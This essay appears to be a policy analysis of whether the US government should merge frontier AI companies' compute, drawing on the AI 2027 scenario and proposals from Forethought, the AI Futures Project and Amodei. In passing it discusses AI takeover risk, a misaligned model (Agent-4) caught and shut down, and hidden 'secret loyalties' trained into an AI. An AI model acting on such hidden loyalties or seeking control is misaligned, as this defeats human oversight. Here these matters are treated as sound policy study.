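AI 2027 makes the choice of recipient easy because OpenBrain is at least three months ahead of every other American company. The government would have had a much harder choice in November 2026, when Epoch AI found Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models roughly tied, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

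In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, writes that the leaders often trade places within weeks. By the time the government had chosen a winner and negotiated the transfer, another company might have the best model. OpenAI used almost 50% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so choosing OpenAI would have left the government with less to move. But officials could also choose the company they got along with better. One outcome jhallard considers is that the government backs a willing developer that isn't the most capable, which is easy to imagine given the treatment of Anthropic.

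A tie also makes a company's consent harder to get. A company nine months behind may expect to lose the race anyway, but one level with OpenBrain has no reason to. Its leaders would be closing a project that could win, and they could reasonably ask why OpenBrain shouldn't sell to them instead.

The companies may not stay tied until late 2027. In AI 2027, small leads grow because better AIs do more of the research, and a company's lead could already be larger in its unreleased models than in its public ones. The deal becomes more plausible if one company takes a clear lead.

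### Security and existing customers

OpenBrain also has to bring the new data centers up to the required security standard. In AI 2027, it is already benefiting from the extra compute a month after the deal. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The comparison is rough, because the clearance concerned a company's fitness for classified work, and officials would presumably move faster in a crisis.

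OpenBrain could avoid much of the delay by moving its customers to the new sites and keeping its secret research in the data centers it has already secured. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users. A company with the same split could nearly double its research compute by moving all of its customers elsewhere.

A company whose software runs on Nvidia chips would need time to adapt it to some of the hardware it took over. Anthropic, for example, uses large numbers of Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs alongside Nvidia's. jhallard thinks a developer could take over existing capacity within weeks, but only if it can get the data center working for its own purposes.

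The trailing companies have customers too. If they also spend about half of their compute on serving them, and the government lets those services continue, only about 14% of world compute would have been available to transfer at the end of 2025. OpenAI would have ended up with 25%, half of what OpenBrain gets. This would still have been between four and five times what all Chinese companies owned, close to the advantage in the scenario. The government might therefore get most of the strategic benefit without shutting down products that businesses and the public rely on.

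### Would the researchers stay?

Taking over a company's chips doesn't transfer what its staff know. jhallard compares AI developers to professional sports teams. There is no reliable method for building a leading model, and much of the work depends on a small number of researchers whose judgment nobody has written down. Many are already rich, they can easily change employers under California law, and they often care more about a company's mission than about pay. Meta used enormous pay packages to hire top researchers from its rivals, but jhallard argues that it still failed to catch up with the leaders.

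In this account, coercion damages the company gradually. People stop working late and start documenting their decisions to protect themselves. Then a few senior researchers leave, probably beginning with those who work on alignment, and managers spend months reorganizing their teams. Investors become nervous, customers notice that the products are falling behind, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

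This is a thought experiment, and Anthropic's experience so far doesn't support it. The company kept growing quickly after the government's threats, and in November its best model was still among the top two. But the government never took control of Anthropic. Its staff were defending their employer's position, which may have made them more loyal, and they might have reacted very differently to an order to work for OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety.

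Automation weakens the argument from know-how. jhallard accepts that researchers will lose leverage as AI takes over more of their work, and that a company run by a few executives and many AIs would be much easier for a government to control. In AI 2027, this has happened by November 2027, so OpenBrain needs the trailing companies' chips far more than their staff.

But OpenBrain still needs people it can trust to check the AIs, as the outside researchers did with Agent-4, and jhallard expects alignment researchers to leave first. If the government forced the merger through against these researchers' wishes, OpenBrain could gain compute but lose some of the people best able to tell whether its next model was safe.

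## Would merging the companies' compute be wise?

A merger like the one in AI 2027 would probably lengthen America's lead, but nothing in the deal ensures that anyone will use the lead for safety. The merger would also put the most powerful AI under the control of 10 to 20 people. Since AI 2027 came out, the team behind it and others have proposed ways to slow AI development without merging the companies, and most of these look like better options to try first.

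The argument for consolidation has four steps:

1. More compute speeds up the leading project and lengthens its lead over China.
2. The project can spend a longer lead on safety.
3. With its American rivals gone, the project has less reason to cut corners.
4. One project is easier to protect from spies, and easier to oversee, than six.

Some people expect a single project whether or not it is wise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that some form of government AGI project would begin by about 2027 or 2028, arguing that no startup could handle superintelligence. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt this. It accepts that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, and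 points out that a government can involve itself deeply in AI through defense contracts without merging companies.

### More compute and a longer lead

Extra compute speeds up research, with diminishing returns. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AIs were equally capable. That speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio. If the same relationship held in AI 2027, OpenBrain without the merger would have twice DeepCent's compute and do research about 1.4 times as fast, gaining about 0.4 months on DeepCent each month. With the merger, it would have five times the compute and be about 2.2 times as fast, gaining about 1.2 months each month.

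So the merger would make the lead grow roughly three times faster if China had to do all its own research, but in practice it does only some. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese companies develop themselves from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but says China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have less to copy.

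More chips do nothing to prevent copying. A merged project could make distillation harder by keeping its best models private, as OpenBrain does, but then the public would lose access to them.

The United States also has more room to slow down than OpenBrain did. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an article from the Hoover Institution, puts America's lead at six to nine months and its compute at roughly seven times China's. Parrack puts the compute ratio at nine to one. OpenBrain had only a two-month lead when it gave up Agent-4. A company with three or four times that lead could be cautious for longer before it needed its rivals' chips.

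### Spending the lead on safety

A lead gives a country time to be cautious, but the people in charge still have to choose caution. In AI 2027, China's leaders want both countries to slow down after the merger, but the President chooses "We win, they lose" instead. Forethought gives a political reason to expect this choice. A government that has merged its AI companies to beat China will struggle to explain why the winning project should stop.

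A supporter of consolidation could reply that the committee should decide in advance how to use the compute. OpenBrain could continue its existing work on its original 20% of the world's compute and devote the new 30% to safety research. Such a rule would be a strong argument for the merger, but AI 2027 doesn't describe one. The committee's rules cover who may command the AIs and who may read the logs.

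A company could get the extra compute for safety from its own customers' share instead of from rivals. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. In the main version, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Cutting capability research as well barely improves the result.

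These percentages depend on very uncertain assumptions about how much safety research achieves. But a company could follow Gan's strategy with compute it already controls. Its customers would bear the cost, whereas in the November deal the trailing companies' shareholders bear most of it.

### Racing at home and racing China

Every separate project is another chance for something to go badly wrong. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative case in which three companies, all working under a legal limit on risk, together create a 40% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If the three risks were equal and independent, each would be about 16%, so leaving only one company would cut the total to that level.

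That would be an enormous benefit, but the assumptions favor the merger. The companies use similar methods, so their failures may not be independent. If one company's AI is misaligned, the others' probably are too. A merged project with much more compute would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which could raise its own risk well above 16%.

Competition has some good effects too. Rivals examine each other's systems, and they publish safety research to look more responsible. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits do this, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and admits that commercial competition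 also drives a race to the bottom. But after a merger, a researcher who disliked OpenBrain's safety practices would have no comparable American employer to choose instead.

Closing the American rivals also leaves China's DeepCent in the race. Forethought expects a merger to lead China to centralize its own companies, speed up and try harder to steal American models. China might also blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. In AI 2027, China has already centralized, but its leaders still respond to the merger by considering war.

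A merger could also make an agreement harder to reach. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept limits on AI development that leave it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual deal. A merger might be more useful as a threat than if carried out. The United States could offer to keep its companies separate if China accepted limits that both sides could verify, but it couldn't make that offer after merging them. The threat would work only if China believed the government could carry it out, which the legal and practical obstacles make doubtful.

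### Security and independent checks

Forethought isn't sure that a single project would keep its secrets safer than several companies would. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and the government would help defend it. But a more valuable target attracts more serious attacks, perhaps before its defenses are ready, and a large project has more people and buildings to protect. The government could also help separate companies improve their security, or require them to.

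A more serious danger is that the chosen company wrongly believes its AI is safe. Carrying out the government's August plan would have given OpenBrain two and a half times as much compute just before it built Agent-4. A misaligned AI would then have had half of the world's AI compute, and no other American project could have competed with it. The November merger goes better because OpenBrain has already caught Agent-4 and shut it down. Merging compute is a reasonable response to a lost lead only if the chosen company's AI is trustworthy, and the government would have to judge that quickly.

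Closing the rival companies would make false safety claims harder to catch, because competitors have the technical knowledge to spot them and a strong motive to expose them. Forethought is especially worried about secret loyalties, in which hidden training makes an AI serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Such training would be easier to hide with fewer independent experts.

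In AI 2027 the rival executives join the committee and can read the logs, so some of this scrutiny survives. But they now share in OpenBrain's success and have less reason to publicize its faults. Outside evaluators could replace some of the lost scrutiny, and Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company. But evaluators depend on the project or the law for access, while a competitor can test a public model and announce the results without permission.

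### Control by 10 to 20 people

The Oversight Committee's main protection against a takeover is that its members distrust one another. This works only while they remain divided, and a majority could agree to exclude the rest. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would also give any executive a reason to hesitate before voting against the President.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider several ways the committee's power might end or become permanent. Congress, the courts or some of the committee's own members might act before it has full control, perhaps with AIs helping them understand the stakes. The committee might also gain full control and then either share it or use superintelligence to stay in power indefinitely.

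Early intervention by Congress is the most reassuring of these outcomes, but consolidation makes it less likely. Congress would need good information about the AIs, and probably a capable AI of its own to interpret it. One of OpenBrain's competitors could provide both, but after a merger Congress would depend on OpenBrain. Waiting for the committee to share power voluntarily is even riskier. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but superintelligent AIs could do much of that work.

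Better rules could reduce the danger. Forethought suggests a project that only trains and tests the basic models and shares them with private companies, which then adapt and sell them. But a monopoly can abandon a sharing rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Mainly for this reason, Forethought's tentative best guess is that one Western project would be worse than several.

Forethought says it could easily be wrong, and one reason is that it puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. The AI Futures Project uses 75% as its example for development at full speed. Someone who believes the higher number should be willing to accept more concentration of power in return for safety, but the AI Futures Project doesn't recommend a merger either.

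Using the DPA also raises a worry about presidential power. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the Act has grown from a wartime measure into a general tool of economic intervention, and that administrations of both parties use it to subsidize industries they favor. Closing five companies' AI projects would go much further than a subsidy, and later Presidents could cite it as a precedent in other industries.

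### Public ownership

In August 2026, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders made a different case for government control in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They wrote that the leading AI companies might never be sustainably profitable, because their models are expensive, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. They proposed that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandoned them, and run them for the public.

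Schneier and Sanders propose splitting each company in two. Public laboratories supervised by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional bodies would run the data centers, much as they run water and electricity utilities. This arrangement would be far more accountable than the Oversight Committee, on which Congress has no seat, and it would spread control of the hardware among many owners.

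Schneier and Sanders's plan applies only if the companies fail, and in late 2026 they weren't failing. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Schneier and Sanders dismiss AGI as a fanciful goal. Their proposal is meant to make AI serve the public, and it offers little to a government that fears losing a race to superintelligence.

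### The AI Futures Project's plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a plan that the group recommends, called Plan A, whereas AI 2027 was a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China act together to delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that the delay would give society more time to prepare. Plan A differs from the slowdown ending of AI 2027 in almost every important respect.

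| | AI 2027, slowdown ending | AI 2040, Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops the most advanced AI | One American project and one Chinese project | Several companies in several countries |
| Relations with China | A race, then a settlement in 2028 | An early agreement with verified limits |
| Who can check the work | The Oversight Committee | Outsiders, who can see everything except the model weights |
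| Arrival of superintelligence | 2028 | 2040 |

The group never recommended the slowdown ending, so this isn't quite a change of mind. It also has fallback plans, which, according to a column by the Japanese company Timewell, include sabotaging China's progress (Plan B), using some of the American lead to work on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S). The slowdown ending is closest to Plan C, so a merger might still be part of its plans if negotiations with China failed.

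The AI Futures Project prefers other methods. Its August proposals mention the DPA as one possible way to control the supply of compute, but their four main options are a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, a rule that only older models may help with AI research, and a legal limit on risk.

A government could redirect compute without moving it between companies by setting minimum shares for particular uses. For example, it could require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, and to publish the results of that research. Publication discourages cheating, because a company that disguised capability work as safety research would be giving its discoveries to competitors. The publication requirement would work less well after a merger, because OpenBrain would have no American competitors.

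*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a simpler limit. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by about a year. They think this delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate something like Plan A. A limit on everyone's compute is also harder to abuse than a merger, in which the government decides which company survives.

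Plan A's main weakness is that it needs China's agreement. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy, even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised another objection, doubting that a government convinced of the dangers of superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The reader thought the plan should have considered a takeover of the companies. If the reader is right about the government, it may consolidate the industry even though the AI Futures Project would prefer something else.

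### Amodei's outline of legislation

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes a more modest slowdown that would also keep the companies separate. It outlines a law with five parts, most of which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes and assesses:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
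- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.
- The law would pace the frontier by blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

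The government could also block the training, internal use or release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei opposes a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Anthropic has agreed to try a voluntary 14-day waiting period.

Lifland supports most of the outline but considers it far too weak. By the AI Futures Project's median estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That could erase much of the American lead if China kept its pace, although Chinese companies would also have less to copy. A merger would add to the lead and Amodei's law would use up some of it, but a government could do both. A merged project would need the outside testing even more than separate companies do.

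Officials could use the power to block a model against a company they dislike, and consolidation carries the same risk. Amodei wants a clearly defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgments anyway because the science of measuring models' risks is immature, but he would rather trust the government than the companies.

In September, Karpf objected to Amodei's earlier essay, arguing that the AI industry shouldn't police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that was winning. A law that includes outside testing partly answers this objection. The objection applies more strongly to the Oversight Committee, because technology executives hold about half of its seats.

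Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Lifland wants to go much further, by pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating with China. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Merging the companies' compute would be most useful then, because a larger compute advantage would let the leading project go more slowly and still stay ahead.
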